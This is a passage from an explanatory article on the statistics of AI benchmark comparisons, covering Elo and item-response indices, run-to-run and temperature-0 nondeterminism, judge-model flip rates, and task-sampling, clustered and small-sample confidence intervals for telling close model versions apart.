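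A Bayesian re-analysis from late August 2026 treats each effort setting as a separate test-taker. It also replaces the single capability with four: solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, carrying out long tasks as an agent, and answering the questions in older benchmarks. Each benchmark draws on the four in different proportions. One reason for the change was that most people do nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. A single scale cannot reproduce both patterns. The four-capability version also predicted scores left out of the fit much better.

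A fit with four capabilities could show that two versions with the same overall score have different strengths, such as one being the better agent and the other knowing more science. But estimating four capabilities takes more data than estimating one, and the average test-taker had only about six scores. Repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of capabilities until the re-analysis added two assumptions, one about the order of human skill levels and one that each release in a model family probably improves on the previous one. The second assumption is reasonable for charting progress, but it is a problem when testing whether a new version is better, because it can turn a tie into a small lead if the new model has few scores.

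### The Artificial Analysis Progress Index

Intelligence Index scores are also hard to compare over time. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 61 at its release to 57 on version 5 because the index's components had changed. Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index alongside version 5 to track capability on one continuous scale.

Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the company's evaluations. The index shows each model at its highest-scoring effort setting. Its scale is meant to stay consistent so users can compare models released years apart. In a fit of this kind, old benchmarks can stay in the data after they leave the Intelligence Index. Models tested on both old and new benchmarks link the two, like the older model in the example with X and Y.

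A statistical fit can compare models that took different evaluations, but this adds little for two versions released a few weeks apart, which have usually taken the same ones. The fit weights results by how much they reveal about general capability, while the Intelligence Index weights them by category. Two versions could therefore tie on one index and differ on the other, even when both indices use the same test results.

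### Ratings from human votes

LMArena, a website that started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, ranks models without any marked tasks. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into Elo ratings, where R_i is the rating of model i:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400))

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with an opponent in place of the benchmark. Epoch leaves leaderboards of this type out of the ECI, which needs scores between 0 and 1.

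On the Elo scale, a ten-point lead means winning 51.4% of votes, so establishing one takes many votes. If the two models met only each other and there were no ties, the 95% interval for the gap after n votes would be about ±681/√n points. Narrowing it to ±10 points would take about 4,600 votes, and narrowing it to ±5 points about 18,500. Votes against other opponents also help, though less directly.

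Chatbot Arena calculated intervals for its ratings with the bootstrap, which involves repeatedly drawing a new set of votes at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, and refitting the ratings each time. Each model's interval is the middle 95% of its resulting ratings. The interval accounts for chance in which votes came in, but not for changes in who votes or what they ask for.

The leaderboard also used the intervals to let models share a rank. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own. Suppose three models have intervals of 1494–1506, 1490–1500 and 1474–1486. The first two overlap and share first place, and the third model ranks third because both other intervals lie entirely above its own. Sharing ranks stops readers from making too much of a two-point lead, but a shared rank may only mean that there are too few votes to separate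 the models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies could test many private variants of a model on the site and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of five points, the top score will on average be about ten points above the true rating. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, and the copies received different scores.

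LMArena replied that its rules were public and that it listed scores only for models that developers had released. It also rejected the assumption that the variants were equally good. If they differ, a company that picks the best one has found a better model, and the higher score is partly deserved.

Both arguments are sound, and how much selection inflates a score depends on which votes count. If the listed score uses only votes cast after the choice, the inflation disappears. If it pools them with the earlier votes, and new votes outnumber old ones three to one, a quarter of the inflation remains, or 2.5 points in the example. That could still decide the order of two close versions. A company may also select for what pleases voters, which fresh votes can't correct. Meta promoted Llama 4 with the score of an experimental chat version different from the one it released for download.

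Picking the highest-scoring effort setting, as the Progress Index does, has a similar effect on a smaller scale. If five settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will be too high by 1.2 standard errors on average. This bias mostly cancels when two versions have the same number of settings, but otherwise it favours the version with more.

### What each design offers for two close versions

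Anyone can trace a gap in a weighted average back to component evaluations run on both versions under the same conditions, so it is the easiest of these designs to check and the least affected by other models. Human votes compare the versions most directly, since people see both answers side by side, and with enough votes even a small gap becomes clear. But votes measure preference, which may have little to do with whether a physics answer is right.

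The ECI's advantages are its breadth and its established method for expressing uncertainty. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it used 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, over four times as many as the Intelligence Index. However, a new model version often has only a few results at first, and two versions may have been tested on different benchmarks. The gap between their scores then depends partly on estimates of how hard those benchmarks are.

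The two kinds of index can disagree. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol tied on Artificial Analysis's index but were four points apart on the ECI. If both indices measured a single capability, that gap should have been visible in the component scores, because four ECI points would raise a model's score from 50% to 70% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and from 50% to 58% on one with WeirdML's.

The ECI gap could be partly noise. If both models' intervals were as wide as GPT-5.5's in August, a four-point gap would be significant only if their errors had a correlation of at least about 0.75. The choice of subjects may also have mattered. Lee reported that, on Epoch's separate scores for each subject, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but reached 164 in software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. An index with more mathematics would have favoured GPT-6 Astra.

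## How much a score changes when the same model is tested again

A tester can measure run-to-run noise directly by running the same model on the same tasks again and comparing the scores. The scores can differ because the model chooses words at random, the computation varies slightly between runs, an early choice in a long task affects everything after it, or a grader judges the same answer differently.

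### Random choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Artificial Analysis runs reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6, a setting that keeps this randomness, unless the developer recommends another value. Most leading models on the Intelligence Index can therefore answer the same question differently each time.

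In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on three sets of mathematics problems, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random draws. Scores varied by up to 15 percentage points on AIME'24, which has 30 questions, and by up to 13 on AMC'23, which has 40. The paper describes these figures as standard deviations, but the standard deviation for 30 independent right-or-wrong answers can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The reported figures are more likely the difference between a model's best and worst runs.

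That variation is still large compared with the improvements that developers were reporting. Several teams had trained a small DeepSeek model further and published higher AIME'24 scores. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested these models, the gains all fell within the range of scores that the original model produced by chance. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. The developers they surveyed had used between one and 64.

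### Different answers at temperature 0

At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should give identical answers, but rounding often makes the answers differ. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In an extreme example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

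In a September 2025 paper quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines attributes the varying order to servers processing requests from several users together, in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same request gets slightly different rounding at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that can change which one ranks higher, and all the later text then builds on a different word. The paper rejects the common assumption that the main cause is parallel parts of a graphics chip finishing at unpredictable times.

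In one test, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). All the answers matched when the software did its arithmetic the same way for every batch size. But someone testing a commercial model over the internet can't choose that software or control the batch size.

A model's answer can be worded differently on a second run and still get the same mark. Janghoon Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, put 294 questions to 14 models in August 2026, then repeated the run with the same settings, including temperature 0 and the same seed. Of the 4,116 results, 221 (5.37%) flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no flips and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32. Coding questions accounted for 73 of the flips and mathematics questions for only one, although the test had equal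 numbers of each. Rounding may not explain all the flips, because the requests went through OpenRouter, which can send requests for the same model to different hosting companies.

Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the score. If each flip is equally likely to go either way, the number of correct answers typically changes by about the square root of the number of flips. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32 flips, so a typical change would be nearly six questions, but 16 went each way and its score stayed the same. Grok 4.6 had only 23 flips but gained nine questions, or 3.1 percentage points. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 tied for first place in the first run with 249 correct answers each. When the same two models were tested again, Claude Opus 5 got 252 and Claude Fable 5 got 244, a gap of 2.7 percentage points.

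The flip rate also gives a standard error. If a model solves a task with probability p, two attempts give different results with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the flip rate estimates mean(p_i(1 − p_i)), the run-to-run term in the variance formula. For the average model in Janghoon Lee's study, this estimate is 0.027, which gives a standard error for a single run of √(0.027/294), or about one percentage point.

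### Long tasks

When a model works as an agent, it takes many steps, and each depends on what happened before. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in open-source software. In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens. At token 94, the runs diverged: one planned to search for a particular piece of code, and the other planned to check the source code more generally. The first run then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

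Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, running each of the twelve combinations ten times. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, and the best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Temperature 0 did not make the scores more stable. With one harness, the standard deviation for Qwen3-32B was 0.7 points at its usual temperature and 1.2 at zero. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so the rise may be chance, but the scores clearly still varied. Temperature 0 also cut the score of another model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4%.

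Researchers have made similar measurements for other kinds of agent work. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra at low effort five times on 50 tasks that involve operating a desktop computer. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran the Chinese model GLM-5.1 five times on the same 32 tests. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra and Tencent's Hy4-Preview three times each on 32 tasks, giving agents up to eight hours per task to make scientific software run faster.

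| Source | Model | Tasks | Runs | Standard deviation between runs | Rescaled to 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Three open-weight models | 500 | 10 | 0.7–1.8 | 0.7–1.8 |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 50 | 5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| *AgentLens* | GLM-5.1 | 32 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 32 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | Hy4-Preview | 32 | 3 | 4.4 | 1.1 |

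The standard deviations are in points on each benchmark's 0-to-100 scale. The last column estimates them for 500 tasks of the same kind, using the fact that noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to be noisier, because early differences have more time to grow. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in its first run and 0.10 in its third. But the table doesn't show more noise per task in the eight-hour tasks than in SWE-bench Verified. Partial credit may explain some of this, because it reduces the difference in score between success and failure. A standard deviation from three runs is also very rough. Accelerate Bench scores vary so much mainly because the benchmark has few tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol beat GPT-6 Astra on it by 49.2% to 47.2%, a gap smaller than the standard deviation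 of GPT-6 Astra's score.

The noise comes from tasks that a model solves only some of the time. In *AgentLens*, GLM-5.1 passed 15 of the 32 tests in every run, failed one in every run, and had mixed results on the other 16. GPT-6 Astra was much steadier on the desktop tasks. It fully completed 42 of them in all five runs, six in none, and the other two in four. It failed to complete those two in the same run, which scored 87.6%, while the other four runs scored 91.6%.

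### Graders that change their verdicts

A language model used as a grader has the same sources of randomness as the model it grades. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), two small OpenAI models graded the same answers repeatedly. At temperature 1, the flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 0, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, but GPT-4.1-mini still graded inconsistently on seven of the 29 questions.

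Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four larger judges grade identical answers ten times at temperature 0. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which the judge compares two answers to the same request, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9%. Across the judges and benchmarks, the rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The flips were concentrated in close calls. Where Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict changed at all, its flip rate was about 40%.

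Much of this variation averages out in the total score. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the same models ranked at the top in all ten gradings, although adjacent models in the middle sometimes swapped places. The two Claude Sonnet judges were less consistent, and the models in their top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between gradings. A consistent judge may still be inaccurate, since it can repeat the same mistake in every grading.

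Inconsistent grading changes a score less when there are more tasks. If a grader flips 5% of its right-or-wrong marks, the standard error from grading alone is √(0.025/n), which is 0.3 percentage points for 3,000 answers, as in AA-Omniscience, and 1.6 points for 100 answers. The effect can be larger when an answer must meet every criterion to pass. If the grader for GDP.pdf wrongly fails 1% of met criteria at random, an answer that meets all 13 criteria will fail 12% of the time. Averaging five attempts reduces this noise, but the score will still be too low.

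When agents are tested again, the grader probably causes less of the change in scores than the agent itself does. In *AgentLens*, 60.5% of the variance between runs came from whether the agent reached a correct final state, which formal checks decide. Scores on SWE-bench Verified still varied by several points, even though programs do all the grading.

Speed tests, like graders, can give the same work different scores. When Liu and colleagues measured the same finished programs again, a model's score moved by about 1.5 points.

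### Accuracy and consistency

Two models with the same average score can differ a good deal in how reliably they solve each task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models six times on each of 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. It used two measures: pass@1, the average share of attempts that succeed, and pass^4, the chance that four attempts at the same task all succeed. If a model solves a task in five of its six attempts, its pass@1 for that task is 83%, but its pass^4 is 33%, because 5 of the 15 possible sets of four attempts avoid the failure.

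| Model | One attempt succeeds | Four attempts all succeed | Four successes if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 69.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 31.3% |

The last column is the single-attempt score raised to the fourth power. GPT-6.2 Astra's score when all four attempts must succeed is far above that figure and close to its single-attempt score, so nearly all its failures are on tasks that it fails every time. Its score would hardly change if it took the test again. GPT-6 Luna loses 14 points when all four attempts must succeed, so it must solve many tasks only sometimes.

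Kelly and colleagues' strictest measure groups similar tasks in fours and requires success in all 16 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on it and GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4%. On single attempts the two versions differed by only one point, with a 95% margin of about 2.2 points if their errors are independent. On the strict measure they differed by nine points, with a margin of about 7.2. Measuring consistency can therefore distinguish two versions whose single-attempt scores are too close to tell apart.

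The strict measure reflects consistent failures as well as run-to-run noise. On average, about half of the lost score came from tasks that a model failed in all six attempts. The designers had also chosen tasks that at least one earlier model sometimes got wrong.

Artificial Analysis uses a measure of this kind, which requires five successes in five attempts, for a data-analysis benchmark outside the Intelligence Index. Within the index, it averages the attempts, so a model that always solves the same half of the tasks gets the same score as one that solves each task in half of its attempts.

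### What repeats achieve

Two models can have the same expected score but very different amounts of noise. If a model has an independent 50% chance of solving each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, it will solve 33 on average, with a standard deviation of √(66 × 0.25), or about four tasks (6.2 percentage points). A model that always solves only the same 33 tasks will score exactly 50% every time.

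For a fixed set of tasks, only the run-to-run part of the variance formula matters, and it gives these standard errors:

| Chances on the 66 tasks | One repeat | Three repeats | Ten repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 6.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 22 always solved, 22 never, 22 at 50% | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 33 always solved, 33 never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures are in percentage points. Real agents probably fall between the first two rows. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which corresponds to 4.1 points on 66 tasks of the same kind. Averaging three repeats would reduce that to 2.4 points, and averaging ten would reduce it to 1.3. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a weight of 10%, so with the three repeats that Artificial Analysis uses, its run-to-run noise alone would give the index an error of about a quarter of a point.

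In practice a tester has to estimate the true chances from the repeats. *RecurSciBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific research by agents, calculates how much each task's results vary between runs and then combines these figures across tasks. The agent EvoScientist scored 50.5 (standard error 0.6) before a round of self-improvement and 50.9 (standard error 0.35) after it. The gain of 0.4 was smaller than its own standard error of about 0.7.

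Each further repeat reduces the noise by less than the one before. In the example with 4.1 points of noise, going from one repeat to three takes 132 more attempts and removes 1.7 points. Going from three to ten takes another 462 attempts and removes only 1.1 points. Small differences therefore take many runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, a tester would need about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement, and 36 runs for a one-point improvement.

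Artificial Analysis mostly uses repeats on components with few tasks, where they matter most. The five components with three or five repeats have between 40 and 132 tasks each, while HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience have at least 1,000 each and need only one attempt per task. AA-Briefcase is the exception, because it has 91 tasks and a weight of 15% but gets only one attempt per task. The company removes one source of chance there by always using the same judge for a given rubric check.

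Epoch AI repeats its tests more often, running most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and on a set of competition mathematics problems, and eight times on another mathematics benchmark. It publishes scores with a range of one standard error either side. Over 16 runs on GPQA Diamond, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. The benchmark has 198 questions, so run-to-run noise can account for at most √(0.25/(198 × 16)), or 0.9 points. Nearly all the remaining error comes from the choice of questions.

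## How much a score depends on which tasks were chosen

Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, and a different 70 of the same kind would give every model a somewhat different score. That difference counts as error if the score is used to make claims about scientific work in general, but not if the claims are only about these 70 tasks.

Some claims about new versions concern only a fixed list of tasks. A developer may run the same tests before every release to check that nothing has stopped working, and a researcher may try to reproduce a published score. For both, only run-to-run noise matters, and the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives too wide an interval, as NIST's *New Report* shows with results from GPQA Diamond. But people who say that a new version is better at science, or worth a higher price, are making a claim about more than the tasks in the test, so their intervals have to include task-sampling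 noise.

One argument for leaving out the uncertainty from task choice is that the wider pool of tasks doesn't exist, and a probability based on random draws that never took place is hard to interpret. Several evaluators treat the tasks as fixed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives examples including OpenAI's safety reports and the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. OpenAI warns that its method "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Messing recommends reading such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty, which seems right for an index.

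Survey statistics treats the two views as ends of one scale. If a benchmark is a random draw of n tasks from a pool of N, and the scores have variance Var across tasks, then task-sampling noise alone gives the standard error

SE = √((1 − n/N) × Var/n)

When the benchmark contains the whole pool, the error is zero. With 70 tasks from a pool of 100, it is 55% of the error for an unlimited pool, and with 70 from 7,000 it is over 99%. The correction for a finite pool therefore matters when the pool is small, but for scientific work in general the pool is so large that it makes no difference. When Qiu (2026) predicted the spread of scores on two benchmarks in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, leaving out the finite-pool corrections made the predictions off by 13% to 35%.

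### Standard errors from task-level scores

Miller starts from one score per task. If s_i is the model's average score on task i over all repeats, and s̄ is the average over the n tasks, then

SE = √(Σ(s_i − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)))

Calculating the standard error from the standard deviation of the task scores s_i handles repeats correctly, because three attempts at one task go into a single s_i. It also handles partial credit, where the simpler formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives only an upper limit. Suppose a model averages 46% on the 132 tasks of FrontierCode. The simpler formula gives a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, but if the task scores have a standard deviation of 35 points, the correct figure is 3.0. Miller found that Meta's report on Llama 3 used the simpler formula for partial-credit measures, which made some of its intervals too wide.

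Two sets of tasks can have the same average score but differ in how much that score depends on which tasks were chosen. In NIST's data, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Scores on the table problems varied more from question to question, while answers to the logic problems varied more between attempts at the same question. Adding questions would therefore reduce the uncertainty in the average relatively more for the table problems, while repeating each question more times would help relatively more for the logic problems.

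### Tasks that share a source

Miller's formula assumes that designers drew each task independently. Many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks instead, such as several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, where a cluster c is a group of related tasks:

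SE = (1/n) √(Σ_c (Σ_{i in c} (s_i − s̄))²)

The inner sum adds up how far the scores on one cluster's tasks are above or below the average. Deviations in opposite directions mostly cancel, but if all the scores are on the same side of the average, the sum is large, and squaring it makes it count heavily. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller's clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times the ordinary one.

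The same effect has a simpler approximate form for planning a test. If each source supplies m tasks, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two tasks from the same source, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Qiu measured ρ for problem templates and for software repositories. GSM-Symbolic contains many variants of each school mathematics template, and a small mathematics model's results on variants of the same template had a correlation of 0.74. The standard deviation of the score between draws of 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. For SWE-bench Verified, where the sources are repositories, Qiu used the results of 129 publicly submitted systems and found a typical correlation of only 0.037. Even so, a score from 40 tasks in two repositories was as uncertain as one from about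 26 randomly chosen tasks.

AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from four scenarios, or about 23 per scenario. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes the scenarios as multi-week projects in fields such as data science, product management and corporate strategy. As a simplified example, suppose a judge compares a new version with its predecessor once on each task, and the new version wins 55% of the time. If the tasks were independent, the win rate would have a standard error of 5.2 percentage points, equivalent to about 37 Elo points, or 0.27 index points at AA-Briefcase's 15% weight in the index. The table shows how this error would grow if tasks in the same scenario were as similar to each other as tasks in other benchmarks are.

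| Tasks as similar as | ρ | Error multiplied by | 91 tasks are worth | Error in index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench tasks from one repository | 0.04 | 1.3 | 50 | 0.4 |
| RACE-H questions on one passage | 0.10 | 1.8 | 29 | 0.5 |
| MGSM translations of one question | 0.28 | 2.7 | 13 | 0.7 |
| DROP questions on one passage | 0.54 | 3.6 | 7 | 1.0 |
| GSM-Symbolic variants of one template | 0.74 | 4.1 | 5 | 1.1 |

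The correlations for RACE-H (another reading test), MGSM and DROP are approximate because they are calculated from Miller's ratios on the assumption that all clusters in a benchmark are the same size.

The first two rows are probably the most accurate. A scenario that is hard for both versions does not affect their win rate against each other, and in Qiu's data the typical correlation within repositories fell to 0.012 after adjustment for task difficulty. According to Artificial Analysis, models complete each task in a separate run without access to their earlier work, so a mistake in week one does not carry over to week three. But a version that improved mainly at data analysis might win most of the tasks in one scenario and few in the others.

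Results from four scenarios give little evidence about which row is right. Suppose the new version won 68%, 44%, 60% and 48% of the tasks in them. These average 55%, with a standard error of 5.5 points. With only four scenarios, a 95% interval must extend 3.18 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, so it runs from 37% to 73%. But with 23 tasks per scenario, chance alone would spread the four percentages about this much, so the example gives no evidence that the scenarios differ.

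Resampling whole scenarios, a common alternative, fails for the same reason. When Qiu did this with SWE-bench repositories, the 95% intervals contained the true score 82% of the time with four repositories, 53% with two and never with one. Estimating ρ from ten other systems' results and widening the ordinary interval accordingly raised the rate to 94% or 95%. Artificial Analysis could make a similar correction using results from the models it has already tested, though these would still show only how models differ across the same four scenarios. Another approach is *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK's AI Security Institute that models the layers of a nested test together.

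Groups of tasks are clusters in this sense only if a new edition could use different groups. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks in ten professional domains. If a new edition would cover the same ten domains, they are a fixed part of the design and add no sampling error. AA-Briefcase's scenarios are more like a sample, because its designers could have built four other projects. Qiu demonstrated the difference with 500 mathematics problems grouped by subject and level. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 58% of the time when the mix of groups changed from draw to draw, and 99% of the time when the mix was fixed.

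### Intervals for small benchmarks

Even with independent tasks, the usual 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors each way can be too narrow. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 sets of results with 3 to 100 tasks each. At 100 tasks, the intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and with fewer tasks they contained it less often.

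The approximation is worst near 0% and 100%. If a model fails every task, p(1 − p) is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point however few tasks there were. The tester also estimates the standard error from the same few results, so a score near zero that is too low by chance gets an interval that is too short.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for right-or-wrong answers. The Wilson interval is

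(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

It moves the centre towards 50% and stays between 0% and 100%. The Bayesian alternative first treats every true score from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After S successes and F failures, the plausible scores follow a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. The table applies all three methods to one attempt at each of 40 tasks, the number in the index's CritPt subset.

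| Tasks solved | Usual interval | Wilson | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.8% | 0.1% to 8.6% |
| 2 of 40 | −1.8% to 11.8% | 1.4% to 16.5% | 1.5% to 16.5% |
| 28 of 40 | 55.8% to 84.2% | 54.6% to 81.9% | 54.5% to 81.9% |

The choice of formula hardly matters for a model that solves 28 of 40 problems. The leading models score between about 45% and 70% on several of the small components, so for them the number of tasks is a bigger problem than the formula. The formula matters more for weak models on hard benchmarks, and it will matter for the leading models as they approach 100%.

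Both replacements assume a single mark per task, but CritPt has five attempts at each problem. Entering all 200 attempts as separate tasks would make the interval too narrow, and entering only the 40 problems would make it somewhat too wide. Bowyer and colleagues also give a Bayesian method for clustered questions, which a tester can use here by treating each problem as a cluster of five attempts. In their simulations of clustered data, it was the only method whose coverage came close to 95% at every benchmark size.

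### Errors that more tasks do not remove

Besides the tasks, testers choose the wording of the prompt, the temperature and the grader. An interval computed from one combination doesn't show how much the score would change under another. Messing found that leaving out this variation made the usual standard error 43% too small on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and 57% too small on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) summarizes Messing's result as standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true errors about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the reported ones.

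For the safety benchmark, Messing collected 141 responses from four models and had three language models judge whether each was safe. Each judge rated every response eight times under each combination of five prompt wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 judgements. Because every combination occurred, Messing could split the variance by source. The largest share, 44%, came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, mostly borderline ones. Prompt wording and temperature contributed less than 5% each. Using one judge instead of three would have roughly doubled the variance of the final estimate, while doubling the number of responses would have cut it by 39%.

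These percentages do not apply directly to a comparison of two versions. The MMLU figure includes uncertainty about which models to test, which is irrelevant when the two models are already chosen. A judge that is strict with every model lowers both scores similarly, so it has little effect on the difference between them. The comparison can still be wrong if a judge or prompt suits one version better than the other.

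Error from the choice of judge and prompt wording does not shrink as the benchmark grows, unlike task-sampling noise. Messing tested one judge and one prompt wording on recorded votes from Chatbot Arena, taking the average over all judges and wordings as the truth. The 95% intervals were about right with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the truth only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed them around a slightly wrong value.

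Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a predecessor of one of the index's components, is more directly relevant. It used 22,198 attempts by 17 models at 89 tasks in six harnesses. The leaderboard's intervals, which counted only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of models with adjacent ranks. After Messing added task-sampling noise and the tendency of some models to do better in some harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The harness tendency alone had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. It counts as error for someone who wants to know which model is better at terminal work in any harness, but not for someone who will use the same harness.

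### Nine benchmarks as a sample

The component evaluations are themselves a small selection from the hundreds that Artificial Analysis could have used. A simple way to see how much a ranking depends on that selection is to drop one benchmark at a time and recompute the index from the rest. If G is the gap between two models on the full index, w_j is the weight of component j and d_j is the gap on that component, then the gap without it is

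(G − w_j d_j) / (1 − w_j)

In October, Claude Opus 5.5 narrowly led GPT-6 Astra overall, scoring four points higher on FrontierCode and four points lower on Terminal-Bench-Science. If the unrounded lead was exactly one point, dropping FrontierCode would cut it to 0.5, and dropping Terminal-Bench-Science would raise it to 1.9. Dropping a component reverses the order if the leader's advantage on that component is greater than the overall lead divided by the component's weight. For a one-point lead and a 15% weight, that threshold is 6.7 percentage points.

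We can also calculate a rough standard error for the choice of benchmarks. If the nine were independent draws from a large pool, the standard error of the gap would be the standard deviation of the component gaps times √(Σw_j²). With the current weights, the multiplier is 0.35, the same as for eight equally weighted benchmarks. Component gaps with a standard deviation of five percentage points would therefore give an error of about 1.8 index points. This overstates the error from selection alone, because the component gaps also contain noise from their own tasks and because designers fill four fixed categories instead of drawing at random. Still, it suggests that a lead of one or two points is weak evidence of which version would win on another reasonable set of nine.

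*Safety-Flag* (2026) applies the dropping procedure to a leaderboard of five content-moderation models, recomputing their rankings with each of seven benchmarks left out in turn. It also reduces the number of tasks per benchmark from 200. One ranking of the five models stayed the same in 92% of random draws with 50 tasks per benchmark, and in every draw with 100. Rankings of clearly different models are easy to reproduce, so this is little evidence that the order of two nearly tied models would be as stable.

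Models with nearly equal scores change places more easily when the tasks change. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) took pairs of models from different families that were at most one percentage point apart and rescored them on tasks that showed little tendency to favour one family over another. On four of five benchmarks, more pairs changed places than after comparable random changes to the task mix, although the overall rankings stayed stable. Two versions from the same developer may be less affected by this kind of bias, since they probably share many strengths. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analysed leaderboards that included 4,507 model entries scored on 24 tasks, and similarly found that the risk of manipulation was greatest for models that were already competitive.

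*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites work by Hardt showing that adding weak models can also reorder leaderboards that combine many tasks. Adding models doesn't change an average of plain percentages, so in the Intelligence Index it could affect only the Elo ratings from AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis freezes.

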